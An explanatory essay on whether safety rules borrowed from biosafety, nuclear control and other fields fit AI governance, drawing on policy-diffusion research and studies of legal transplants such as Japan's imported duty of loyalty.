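# Borrowed Safety Rules: Whether Codes Copied from Biotechnology and Nanotechnology Fit AI

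## What a borrowed safety rule is, and how to tell whether it still works

A borrowed safety rule is a rule that one field takes from another. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, have borrowed or proposed to borrow rules from biology laboratories, nuclear arms control, aviation and banking. In September 2023, for example, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about catastrophic risk, which it defined as the risk of harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic (2023) described these levels as "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's practices, equipment and building to the danger of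 the work.

The biosafety levels are the template here, meaning an existing rule or institution that a later one openly follows. Anthropic itself noted that the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI levels deal with systems that nobody had yet built, so the company would have to start applying its policy before it could finish writing it. This difference raises the question of whether the policy copied the parts that made the older rule effective along with its name and layout, though it does not make the borrowing a mistake.

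The same question applies to several other AI commitments. In July 2023, Anthropic and other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on managing the risks of their systems. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments secured promises from 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, that in the extreme they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Anthropic and other companies also publish their own policies for catastrophic risks from their most capable models, known as frontier safety frameworks. All of these commitments began as voluntary codes, which organisations have no legal duty to accept.

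### Wording and mechanism

A speed limit outside a school has a wording, which is the number on the sign, and a mechanism that makes drivers slow down, such as a camera that photographs number plates and a court that collects the fines. The owner of a private car park can put up an identical sign with no camera or court behind it. Some drivers will still slow down, out of habit or because they assume someone is watching, so the copied sign has some value. But it works worst on drivers in a hurry, who are the ones the camera was installed to slow down.

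Lawyers call a rule that one legal system takes from another a transplant, and the term works equally well for rules that pass between professions or industries. They have argued for decades about what happens when only the wording is copied. *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* (Graziadei, 2006) traces the debate to Alan Watson's book *Legal Transplants* (1974) and to Pierre Legrand, who disputed whether transplants were possible at all. The history of the French civil code of 1804 gives some support to both sides. The Netherlands and Italy each enacted what was largely a translation of it, and much of the code became established there. Yet French courts built a broad system of strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault, on one article about damage caused by things in a person's custody. Dutch and Italian courts, which had inherited the French model,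 did not. Most of the rule's force in France came from how judges applied it, and translating the code did not transfer that to other countries.

Development economists have a harsher term for copies that lack a working part, "isomorphic mimicry". *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) applies it to organisations that copy the outward form of successful institutions elsewhere and so hide the fact that they do not function. Its plainest example comes from the Solomon Islands, where an international mission to restore order after years of violence built a modern jail and courthouse for millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while magistrates rarely visited and a backlog of 800 cases grew. In Mozambique, the donors' grading scheme for public finance gave the country an average of B on indicators of formal change, such as new laws and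 systems, but C on indicators of how officials carried them out. Officials there complained that they lacked the management skills the new systems required.

Pritchett and colleagues do not assume that anyone in these cases meant to deceive. Donors reward governments for adopting recognised best practice, often without looking at performance, and governments respond by adopting it. Pritchett and colleagues chose their cases from countries they knew well, so the cases show that mimicry happens and how it can persist, but not how common it is among copied rules.

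### Why one body copies another

Political scientists call the process by which one government's or organisation's policy choice affects another's policy diffusion. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separate four routes by which it happens:

- Learning: a government adopts a policy because evidence from earlier adopters suggests that it works.
- Emulation, which they mostly call imitation: a government adopts a policy because of who else has it, without regard to its results.
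- Competition: a government adopts or avoids a policy because of what it stands to gain or lose economically, given what its neighbours have done.
- Coercion: a more powerful body makes refusal costly, as when the threat of losing federal highway money pushed American states into lower speed limits and higher drinking ages.

*The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) illustrates the first two with a child who keeps away from a hot burner after seeing someone touch it, and a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. It also explains that one country can coerce another through sanctions or aid with conditions.

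The route matters because it affects what the borrower finds out. A government that learns has to look at results, so it may notice which part of the policy produced them, whereas one that emulates can copy the wording without checking the results. The routes are hard for an outsider to distinguish. When a neighbouring city bans smoking in restaurants, a council gains some evidence, worries about losing diners and sees an example to follow, all at once. Shipan and Volden concede that the four categories are more distinct in theory than in practice, so we can infer little about an AI company's reasons from the fact that it has adopted a laboratory's terminology.

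### Argument by analogy in AI governance

Borrowing usually starts with a claim that AI resembles something else. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) lists 55 such comparisons, from brains and aliens to electricity and nuclear weapons. Each tends to suggest a set of rules. A lawmaker who regards an AI system as a product will turn to product safety law, which can miss risks that arise while a company is still developing the system. Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms shaped much of the early debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. But the comparison people hear only partly determines which policies they prefer. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing. People who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health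 measures, but most of them still preferred policing.

Writers on AI safety still borrow from other fields. In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari looked to the monitoring of bank transactions, drug side effects and aviation incidents for lessons on supervising AI models in use.

Two works examine such comparisons at length. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, set AI beside nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to reuse their rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The study compares the four on characteristics that affect how far anyone can govern them:

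| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The factor in the last row strongly influenced the outcomes. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely by monitoring things that inspectors can find and count, such as fissile material and delivery systems. The United States also tried to restrict strong encryption by treating it as a munition and limiting its export. But encryption is mostly knowledge and software, and determined users obtained it anyway. American software firms lost sales to foreign rivals, and weakened versions made for export left security holes that researchers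 were still finding in 2023.

Vermeer concludes from this that parts of the nuclear model may fit if dangerous AI needs scarce resources and controllable hardware. If AI poses little risk, the private standards bodies that run the Internet are a better guide. If it is both dangerous and easy to build, the geneticists' consensus-building may work better than export controls. Overall, Vermeer finds that "AI is like all these examples, and none of them". Some entries in the table depend on how each technology is defined. Genetic engineering is listed as having no military use only because Vermeer excludes biological weapons and describes the field as it was in the 1970s. Vermeer also took the four technologies from other people's proposals, so the study cannot show that they are the best available comparisons.

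In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases, preprints and policy reports and found 43 works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. They covered the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Even among these works, the proposal for an "IAEA for AI" drew heavy criticism. Critics argued that the agency itself has had trouble with enforcement, that software is difficult to monitor, that AI develops quickly and private companies lead the work, and that there is no shared alarm comparable to that after Hiroshima. Several authors answered that inspectors could track advanced computer chips instead of uranium. However, chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect, and a trained model can spread as a file once someone releases it.

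Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy, arguing that most of its uses do not require close similarity. Nuclear history is a source of concepts, such as deterrence, and of warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946. That plan would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The analogy also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of comparison as a way of thinking, but it gives much less support to copying a particular rule, since Hatz accepts that direct transfer does require close similarity. The review also covers only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it is little evidence of how many other scholars find the case useful.

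### The case for borrowing

There are still good reasons to borrow rules. Regulators of new technologies face the Collingridge dilemma, which Vermeer illustrates with the Internet. A young technology is easy to change but its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time the harms are clear, the technology is hard to change. An existing rule gives regulators something to apply early on, before they know enough to design one from scratch. Judges, officials and engineers also already understand it, and Maas observes that administrators often find it easier and cheaper to extend an old law by analogy than to write a new one. The advantage can be even greater among states, because amending a treaty may take years and reopen bargains that were hard to strike.

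The best argument for borrowing a safety rule is that somebody has already tried it. Even Pritchett and colleagues, severe critics of transplanted institutions, accept copying where a problem has a universal technical solution, such as an effective low-cost vaccine, which works in much the same way in any country. They argue that each country has to rebuild much of its courts and schools for itself, because these depend on a great many individual judgements by local staff. Most safety rules have some elements that are technical and some that depend on local institutions. A specification for an air filter transfers easily, while an inspector's authority to close a laboratory depends on the law and on who employs the inspector.

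### Five questions to put to a copied rule

One can check whether a copied rule has kept its mechanism by asking five questions that cover most of what matters, first about the original and then about the copy.

1. Who can impose a cost for a breach? A funder can withhold money and a court can fine or imprison. When a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies, in violation of ministry regulations, a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers had known of the work and had not stopped it, so the penalty came only after the harm.

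2. Who checks? An outsider with the right to enter and look is in a stronger position than one who reads what the organisation chooses to report. The answer depends partly on the object, since an inspector can weigh uranium but cannot weigh an algorithm.

3. Can anyone measure the hazard well enough to trigger the rule? A laboratory can usually name the organism in its freezer and look up the precautions. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon were "fundamentally difficult", and that experts still disagreed about how such an attack would unfold. A safeguard that starts at a threshold is only as dependable as the test for reaching it.

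4. How many actors must comply, and how hard do they compete? In the 1970s a fairly small community of biologists observed a voluntary pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, although no law obliged them to. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Developers ignored it, and according to Vermeer so did many of the people who had written or signed it.

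5. Does anyone revise the rule on evidence? American controls on encryption fell within a few years of a critical report from the National Academies in 1996, with help from court cases and new legislation. Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the third version its most significant update, and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as it stood in July, the notes on AI Safety Levels are in an appendix. Frequent revision can mean that an organisation is learning. It can also mean that a company has found a promise inconvenient, and the way to tell is to ask what new evidence came before the change.

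## How policies spread: studies of learning and imitation

Suppose Oakland limits smoking in restaurants a year after San Francisco does. Oakland's council may have learned from San Francisco's results, simply emulated a bigger city, or paid no attention to San Francisco at all. A map of adoptions looks the same in all three cases. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare the last case to people who open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. According to *How do public officials learn about policy*, a paper on a field experiment, governments of the same party are especially likely to act alike without paying attention to each other, because similar voters elected them and bring them similar problems.

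Researchers therefore look for evidence beyond the map, such as timing. Shipan and Volden expect emulation to be quick, because a council that only wants to look like its neighbour has no reason to wait for results. If it doesn't act soon, it will probably copy something else instead. The effect of learning should last longer, because results can take months or years to appear and remain relevant once known.

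The two routes also differ in how governments respond to results. A government that learns should reject a policy that failed elsewhere, however many others have adopted it, while one that emulates looks at whether its peers regard the policy as normal. Maggetti and Gilardi describe this as a shift in the burden of proof from a new policy's supporters to its opponents, who have to justify refusing it once it is widely accepted.

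The text of a law also gives some evidence of whether a government learned from another's law or emulated it. A government that learns has more reason than one that emulates to change the parts that worked badly or don't suit local conditions. But this evidence is weak by itself, since a government that has studied a law and found it sound may also copy it word for word.

### A worked example

The council of a town with ten neighbours is considering a road-safety rule. The rule is worth its cost if it cuts accidents by at least 5 per cent. Before looking at other towns' experience, the council expects a cut of 4 per cent.

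A council that learns combines this prior belief with the results from earlier adopters. It weights each figure by its precision, which is one divided by the variance, so that noisy figures get less weight. If μ₀ is the prior expectation and p₀ its precision, and x₁ to xₙ are the results in n towns with precisions p₁ to pₙ, then the updated expectation is:

(p₀μ₀ + p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ) / (p₀ + p₁ + … + pₙ)

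The formula assumes that the rule has the same underlying effect everywhere and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If the prior belief has a variance of 8 and each town's result has a variance of 16, the prior has twice the weight of one town's result, and the formula reduces to (2 × 4 + the sum of the results) / (2 + the number of towns). A council that emulates ignores the results and adopts the rule once five of its ten neighbours have it.

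| Earlier adopters | Average cut in accidents | Learner's updated expectation | Learner | Emulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 towns | 8% | (8 + 48) / 8 = 7% | Adopts | Adopts |
| 6 towns | 1% | (8 + 6) / 8 = 1.75% | Declines | Adopts |
| 2 towns | 10% | (8 + 20) / 4 = 7% | Adopts | Waits |

A council that learns from others and one that imitates them choose differently when a common rule works badly or a rare one works well. When a rule is both common and effective, the two councils behave the same way, so a researcher who studies only such rules will struggle to tell learning from imitation.

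Real governments rarely look at all the evidence. Meseguer distinguishes rational learning, in which a government considers all relevant experience wherever it comes from, from bounded learning, in which it takes shortcuts such as giving too much weight to nearby countries. The second row of the table shows how much this can matter. Suppose that accidents fell by 11 per cent in the nearest town but rose by 1 per cent in each of the other five, so that the average cut is still 1 per cent. A council that looks only at the nearest town expects a cut of (8 + 11) / 3, or about 6.3 per cent, and adopts the rule, making the same mistake as the emulator even though it acted on evidence.

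### Smoking rules in 675 American cities

Shipan and Volden tested their four routes on the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 residents in 2000. They followed three kinds of law from 1975 to 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and rules that made it harder for young people to get cigarettes. For each city, year and kind of law, they estimated the odds that the city would pass its first such law. They allowed for other influences, including the city's size, income and education, the state's smoking rate and the strength of its tobacco lobby. The table shows how they measured each route and what they found when they tested it alone.

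| Route | Measure | Odds that a city adopts the law |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living in places that already have the law | 49% higher for every extra 10 percentage points |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the law, divided by the city's own population | 33% lower when this ratio rises by about 9 |
| Emulation | Whether the nearest bigger city in the state already has the law | About three times as high if it does |
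| Coercion | Whether the state has its own law, and whether state law restricts local ones | 26% lower with a state law, 94% lower with a restriction on local laws |

In this case, coercion hindered the adoption of local smoking rules. The tobacco industry was losing fights in the cities, so it lobbied states to forbid such rules. In North Carolina, this briefly had the opposite effect. The state gave local governments three months to pass rules before the ban on local rules took effect, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

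The measures of emulation and learning overlap, because a city's bigger neighbour also counts towards the share of the state's population that has the law. When Shipan and Volden put all four routes into one model, a bigger neighbour's law was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of adoption, down from about three times. Much of what had looked like emulation could equally be learning. The learning effect shrank by only about a fifth.

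To test timing, they replaced each measure with its value from two years earlier. The estimated effect of emulation fell by nearly half and became hard to distinguish from chance, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This fits the prediction that emulation fades quickly, although it doesn't show exactly how long the effect lasts.

A bigger neighbour's law had less influence on larger cities. It raised the odds of adoption by 59 per cent in a city of 50,000 people and by 34 per cent in a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. Learning had a stronger effect in larger cities. Each extra percentage point of the state's population covered by the law raised the odds by 3.2 per cent in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7 per cent in a city of 500,000. Shipan and Volden attribute this to the larger and more professional governments of big cities,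 which are better able to study what others have done. Small cities also worried more about losing business to their neighbours, but state governments coerced large and small cities alike.

The study's main weakness is that its measure of learning leaves out how well the laws worked. It counts the share of people already covered by a law, which Shipan and Volden call an "opportunity to learn" because, they reason, officials can find out more about a law when it affects more people. They argue that this measure is adequate for smoking rules, because cities seldom repealed them and health researchers had found that they could reduce smoking without hurting restaurants. But that puts smoking rules in the first row of the worked example, where learners and emulators act alike. A council that copied a law only because it was common would also respond to the share of people covered. The findings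 on timing and city size make learning more plausible than emulation, but they don't rule emulation out.

### Evidence that results matter

Craig Volden used a more direct test in a 2006 study of health insurance programmes for needy children. Maggetti and Gilardi report that American states were more likely to copy programmes that had raised coverage rates while keeping costs low, which suggests that the states considered results and not only who had adopted a programme.

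Volden later studied failure as well, and linked a policy's failure in one state to its abandonment in another, according to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*. States with highly professional legislatures, which paid members almost $100,000 a year, were more likely to drop policies early than states that paid less than $10,000. This resembles the pattern among cities, where better-resourced governments were also more attentive to evidence.

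Maggetti and Gilardi distinguish three ways a policy can succeed: it may achieve its goals, prove easy to carry out, or win political support. Gilardi's 2010 research found that policymakers were, in some circumstances, more likely to copy a policy that had helped the politicians who introduced it win re-election. This fits the usual definition of learning, but the policymakers were learning about the policy's popularity. A body that borrows a safety rule can likewise learn that the rule pleased the public without knowing whether it prevented harm.

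Studies of past adoptions also cannot control which results officials saw. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015) controlled this information through experiments in surveys of local policymakers across the United States. They described commercial zoning and home foreclosure policies that other communities had tried, and asked officials whether they wanted to learn more. Both policies were left-leaning, and conservative officials were less interested than liberal ones. The researchers then varied the descriptions, presenting a policy as a success or a failure and as the choice of Republicans or Democrats. When told either that a policy had succeeded or that Republicans had tried it, conservatives became as interested as liberals who had seen the basic description, and about two-thirds of them wanted to know more.

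So news of who had adopted a policy affected these officials about as much as news of how it had worked, and the same person can evidently respond to both. A conservative might reasonably take Republican support as a sign that a policy will suit conservative voters, so the first response may not be pure emulation. The study also measured only whether officials wanted to hear more about a policy, which is a much smaller step than passing a law.

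Party also seems to matter in actual adoptions. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2022) found that over the previous two decades states tended to adopt policies from states controlled by the same party, even after accounting for voters' political preferences. They add that either learning or shared preferences could explain the broader patterns in how policies spread between states.

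### Chile's pensions and the shortcuts behind copying

In the early 1980s Chile privatised its pay-as-you-go pension system, in which current workers' contributions funded current pensioners' benefits. Many other Latin American governments later adopted versions of the Chilean model. The political scientist Kurt Weyland attributes this spread to three mental shortcuts that psychologists had already identified: people focus most on whatever is vivid or close by (availability), draw broad conclusions from a few early cases (representativeness), and adjust their judgements too little from a starting point (anchoring).

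According to *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform*, supporters of the new model came to see it as inherently superior. They credited privatisation with a rise in Chile's savings and investment, and so with the country's sustained growth from 1985. One country's growth over a few years can have many causes, so in terms of the worked example, these reformers treated a single noisy result as if it were very precise.

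Anchoring affects how much a government changes a policy it has decided to copy. In the usual demonstration, people have a few seconds to estimate a product. Those who see 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 guess higher than those who see the same numbers in ascending order, because the first few numbers set their starting point. Similarly, a minister who starts from Chile's design will tend to change it less than circumstances in the minister's own country would justify. A government can therefore be sincerely interested in results and still end up with a close copy.

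Weyland's explanation therefore falls between learning and emulation as the worked example presents them. It also implies that a borrower's reasons are hard to judge in practice, because officials who rely on shortcuts will truthfully say that they looked at the evidence.

### Copied text in state laws

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, measured copying directly. They collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the American states between 1982 and 2014, and compared them by a method that software also uses to detect plagiarism. It counts how often each word appears in two texts, A and B, after removing common words such as "the". It then calculates their cosine similarity:

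Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in each text. Hansen and colleagues multiplied the result by 100, so texts with the same pattern of word use score 100 and texts with no words in common score 0. They compared each state's law with every earlier version and kept the highest score.

States with less professional legislatures copied more. On one index of professionalism, the predicted score was about 21 points lower for California, the most professional legislature, than for New Hampshire, the least professional. On another index, it was 14 points lower. Staff spending seemed to explain this better than session length or legislators' pay. But the effect was no longer statistically significant in a model with looser assumptions, and Hansen and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive. Scores were also about nine points higher where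 an interest group had circulated a model bill. Later adopters copied more than early ones, which the researchers interpret as states settling on a common text after a period of experiment.

The method counts words and ignores their order and meaning, so it can miss important differences between texts. If one short text uses "permit" twice and "prohibit" once, and another does the reverse, they score 80 on those two words. Oklahoma's 2011 "stand your ground" law, which protects people who use deadly force in self-defence, scored 88 against Florida's 2005 law, even though Oklahoma had made a major change by extending the protection to people at work.

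Legislators can copy a policy without checking its text closely. Missouri legislators passed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error they had copied from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative lawmakers and corporate members. The governor vetoed the Missouri bill.

Copying can also be a sign of learning. A London School of Economics blog (2016) described research that used plagiarism software to see how court rulings affect copying. States generally borrowed about 3 per cent of the text of a new law, but 7 per cent when the Supreme Court had upheld an earlier law and 21.1 per cent when the federal appeals court for their own region had upheld it. That court's rulings bind every state in the region, so they are especially good evidence of which wording will survive a challenge. These legislators copied more because they had better evidence,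 although it showed only whether the law was constitutional, not whether it achieved its purpose.

### The dispute over measurement

Maggetti and Gilardi doubt that researchers have been measuring learning, emulation and competition separately. They reviewed 114 articles from 1990 to 2012 and recorded which indicators researchers had used for each. They left out coercion because they define diffusion as the spread of a policy without a central body coordinating it.

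| Indicator | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar position in a network | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Geographic closeness | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Membership of the same organisations | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Success of the policy | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of earlier adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade between the governments | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Only 18 of the 47 uses under learning involved the policy's success, which Maggetti and Gilardi regard as essential to the idea. Researchers used geographic closeness about equally for learning and emulation, so two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Shipan and Volden's study has the same problem, because it measures learning by counting earlier adopters, weighted by population, and sociologists have often used such counts as a sign of pressure to conform. Maggetti and Gilardi found that articles published after 2008 were somewhat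 more consistent than earlier ones in how they measured learning and competition, but not emulation.

There are several replies, some from the critics themselves. Maggetti and Gilardi recommend measuring one route well rather than several badly, and changing the study's design if no good measure of success exists. Gilardi (2016) points out that researchers can study how policies are abandoned as well as how they are adopted. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion*, argues that qualitative research can help establish that a policy spread from one government to another and identify the route, for example by comparing cases across countries. A researcher who reads a committee's minutes can at least find out whether its members ever discussed results. Hansen and colleagues included the usual predictors of adoption in their model but declined to say which route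 each one represented.

The objection seems right about studies that rely on maps and counts of adopters. It has less force against Volden's work on children's health insurance, which measured success, or against the experiments of Butler and colleagues, who controlled what officials knew. The disagreement is about why governments influence one another, and the objection doesn't cast doubt on the basic finding that they do.

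Researchers' choice of policies introduces a separate bias. Most study policies that spread widely, because those leave the most data. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues examined agreements between American states and concluded that this selection may lead scholars to overestimate the influence of neighbouring states and underestimate the importance of the number of earlier adopters. The bias also leaves the field with few examples of rules that many governments considered and sensibly rejected.

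### Adoption and performance

Nearly all of this research explains only why governments adopt policies. In Shipan and Volden's data, a city that passed a smoking rule counts as an adopter whether or not anyone enforced it. Even clear evidence of learning would show only that officials looked at a rule's results before copying it, and they could still have left out the part that produced those results.

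Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell asked whether copied laws worked. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports that they examined three kinds of law that all or nearly all states had adopted: measures against bullying, bans on vaping by young people, and a model law to encourage organ donation. They estimated how much of each state's text came from other states, then compared those estimates with survey data on young people and the number of registered donors. More copying was associated with about 12 per cent less success. Jansa still thought a copied law was better than none.

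The study did not establish why copied laws did worse. Jansa suggested that legislators who copy a text skip the negotiations that would have exposed practical problems and won the support of the people who must carry out the law. Another possibility is that states with few legislative staff, which tend to copy more, also have weaker agencies to carry out laws. In that case, some of the shortfall would have occurred even if they had written the laws themselves.

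## What happened when laws and hospital checklists were copied

Jansa and Dorrell found that more copying went with less success, but they studied only three kinds of American law. Economists and lawyers have studied how copying turned out in countries that took most of their legal system from abroad. Medical researchers have done the same for hospitals, where they can count infections and deaths before and after staff adopt a safety routine from elsewhere.

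### Legal systems in 49 countries

*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001; published in the *European Economic Review* in 2003) examines why the law works more reliably in some countries than in others. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard sorted 49 non-socialist countries by how each had acquired its first comprehensive modern legal system, usually in the nineteenth century. Ten, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, had developed theirs largely at home, and the other 39 had received theirs from abroad.

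Berkowitz and colleagues called a receiving country "receptive" if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Eleven countries qualified, including Japan and Australia. Japan's drafters began with French models, moved to German law for the final civil code and left room for local custom. Australia's population already knew English law because British settlers had brought it with them. Colombia was among the 28 countries that met neither condition. Its legislators copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly and dropped a rule requiring state approval for new corporations, apparently without considering the effect. Their successors used a Chilean model to restore the rule at the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed it.

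To measure how well the law worked, which they called "legality", the researchers combined five ratings from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

0.381 × efficiency of the judiciary + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × safety from expropriation + 0.384 × safety from broken contracts

They chose the weights by principal components analysis, which finds the single combination that captures the most variation among the ratings, in this case 85 per cent. The countries scored between 8.5 and 21.9, with an average of 16. A regression then gave the following estimate:

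Legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if an unreceptive transplant) − 2.1 (if its law belongs to the French family) + 4.3 (if a member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries)

A non-member with English law would therefore score 16.7 if it had been receptive and 13.7 if it had not, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Receptive countries did about as well as countries that developed their own law. Unreceptive countries also had lower incomes, because legality and income rise together. Colombia's income per head in 1994 was $1,400, and the model predicts it would have been about $3,785 if the country had been receptive.

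The statutes themselves showed no such gap. On an index of shareholders' legal rights, receptive countries averaged 3.3 and unreceptive ones 2.9. On creditors' rights, receptive countries averaged 1.9 and unreceptive ones 2.6. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the unreceptive countries' statutes were of roughly the same quality on paper.

The study has several weaknesses. Only seven countries help to separate the effect of a poor transplant from the effect of OECD membership, because only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD at the start of 1994 and only three of the other 21 did not. Some of the classifications are also debatable. The study counts Hong Kong and Singapore as unreceptive, although both have a reputation for effective courts. The ordinance that brought English law to Hong Kong in 1844 made an exception where local circumstances made that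 law unsuitable, which looks much like adaptation. Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified several countries to check their results, but not these two.

Familiarity is also hard to separate from colonisation. Australia, Canada and New Zealand counted as familiar with English law because settlers had seized power from the people already living there, and those settlers brought capital, skills and political institutions as well as law. The researchers also had no data on how well each country's legal system had worked before the transplant. The study is better evidence that sound statutes can exist alongside weak courts than that Colombia could have nearly tripled its income by copying more carefully.

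Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously recommend that countries borrow laws from those with a similar legal heritage, or else pay for information and training before adopting a foreign law. Many governments already seem to do the former. Spamann (2009) found in *Contemporary Legal Transplants* that the division between common law and civil law still influences whose legal materials a country copies.

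### Japan's duty of loyalty

Japan was receptive to imported law in the 1890s, but not to every later import. In 1950, under American occupation, it amended its Commercial Code to require company directors to "carry out their work loyally in the interests of the corporation". In American law, this duty of loyalty broadly forbids directors from putting their own interests first, and judges use it against schemes that no legislator foresaw.

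Japanese courts took almost forty years to begin actively using it in that way. Milhaupt, in *Global Markets, Domestic Institutions*, attributes the delay partly to civil-law judges' preference for specific articles of a code over broad standards. Judges also had other ways to restrain directors. Tamaruya and Yukioka (2020), in *The Japanese Law of Fiduciaries from Comparative and Transnational Perspectives*, describe a 1968 case about a director who had made his company take over his personal debt. The code restricted direct deals between a director and the company but did not mention this kind of transaction. The Supreme Court extended the restriction to cover it, without relying on the duty of loyalty.

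In 1970 the same court held that the imported article merely spelled out the duty of care that directors already owed. Lawyers still dispute how much weight that ruling deserves. Taoka (2019) points out in *Shaping and Re-shaping the Duty of Loyalty in Japanese Law* that the case was about a political donation and no director had a conflict of interest. No court treated disloyalty as a separate ground for holding a director liable until 1989.

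The 1950 reform also introduced the American derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. Shareholders filed only about 20 of these between 1950 and 1990. Fujita (2005), in *Transformation of the Management Liability Regime in Japan*, blames the filing fee rather than the Japanese distaste for litigation that observers often blamed. Courts based the fee on the total sum claimed for the company, so a shareholder had to pay a large amount in advance for a small personal benefit. In 1993 Japan fixed the fee at 8,200 yen, then less than $100. The number of suits pending in district and high courts rose from 86 at the end of that year to 220 at the end of 1999.

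The lower fee cannot explain the 1989 ruling, which came before it. *Re-examining Legal Transplants* (Hideki Kanda and Curtis Milhaupt, 2003) attributes the duty's long disuse and later revival to how well it fitted the surrounding legal rules and the wider economy. For most of the post-war period, companies and banks held one another's shares, lifelong employees filled the boards, and investors rarely challenged managers. After the economic bubble burst in 1991, scandals and prosecutions gave shareholders reasons to sue and evidence to use in court. In 2000 a court ordered eleven current and former directors of Daiwa Bank to pay $775 million. Aronson's *Learning from Comparative Law in Teaching U.S. Corporate Law* uses the case to teach the duty of care.

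Fujita considers the evidence inconclusive on whether more lawsuits led to better-run companies, partly because a long recession followed the reform. Two studies found that filing a suit had little or a slightly negative effect on the company's share price. A third looked at how share prices reacted to the 1993 reform itself. Shares in companies whose directors were soon sued did worse than others, and shares in those whose directors later lost did worst. Investors apparently expected the reform to catch directors who had behaved badly.

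South Korea and Taiwan also copied the duty of loyalty after financial crisis and scandal. When Milhaupt wrote in late 2002, no court in either place had applied it. Shareholders there faced slow courts and high costs, had no procedure for making a company hand over evidence, and could not count on lawyers to look for promising cases.

### Can a rule move at all?

Legal theorists would disagree about how to interpret this history. Alan Watson regarded borrowing as the main way law grows, and pointed to the spread of Roman law through European societies unlike ancient Rome. He called the transplanting of legal rules "socially easy". Milhaupt replies that this claim depends on three assumptions: that a rule can work differently in its new home without much difficulty, that law often has little effect on how people behave, and that having some set of rules matters more than having the right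 one. The third assumption is true of rules about which side of the road to drive on, but a rule meant to stop directors from stealing, or surgeons from leaving sponges inside patients, has failed if nobody's behaviour changes.

Pierre Legrand, in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), argued that a rule consists of its words and the meaning a particular culture gives them. A country that copies only the words therefore ends up with a different rule. The Japanese judges who read "loyalty" as another name for care are a good example. But Legrand's definition makes it almost impossible to copy a rule successfully, because any change in meaning counts as a new rule, however well that rule works. It also gives no reason to expect that judges would later start using the duty much as Americans do.

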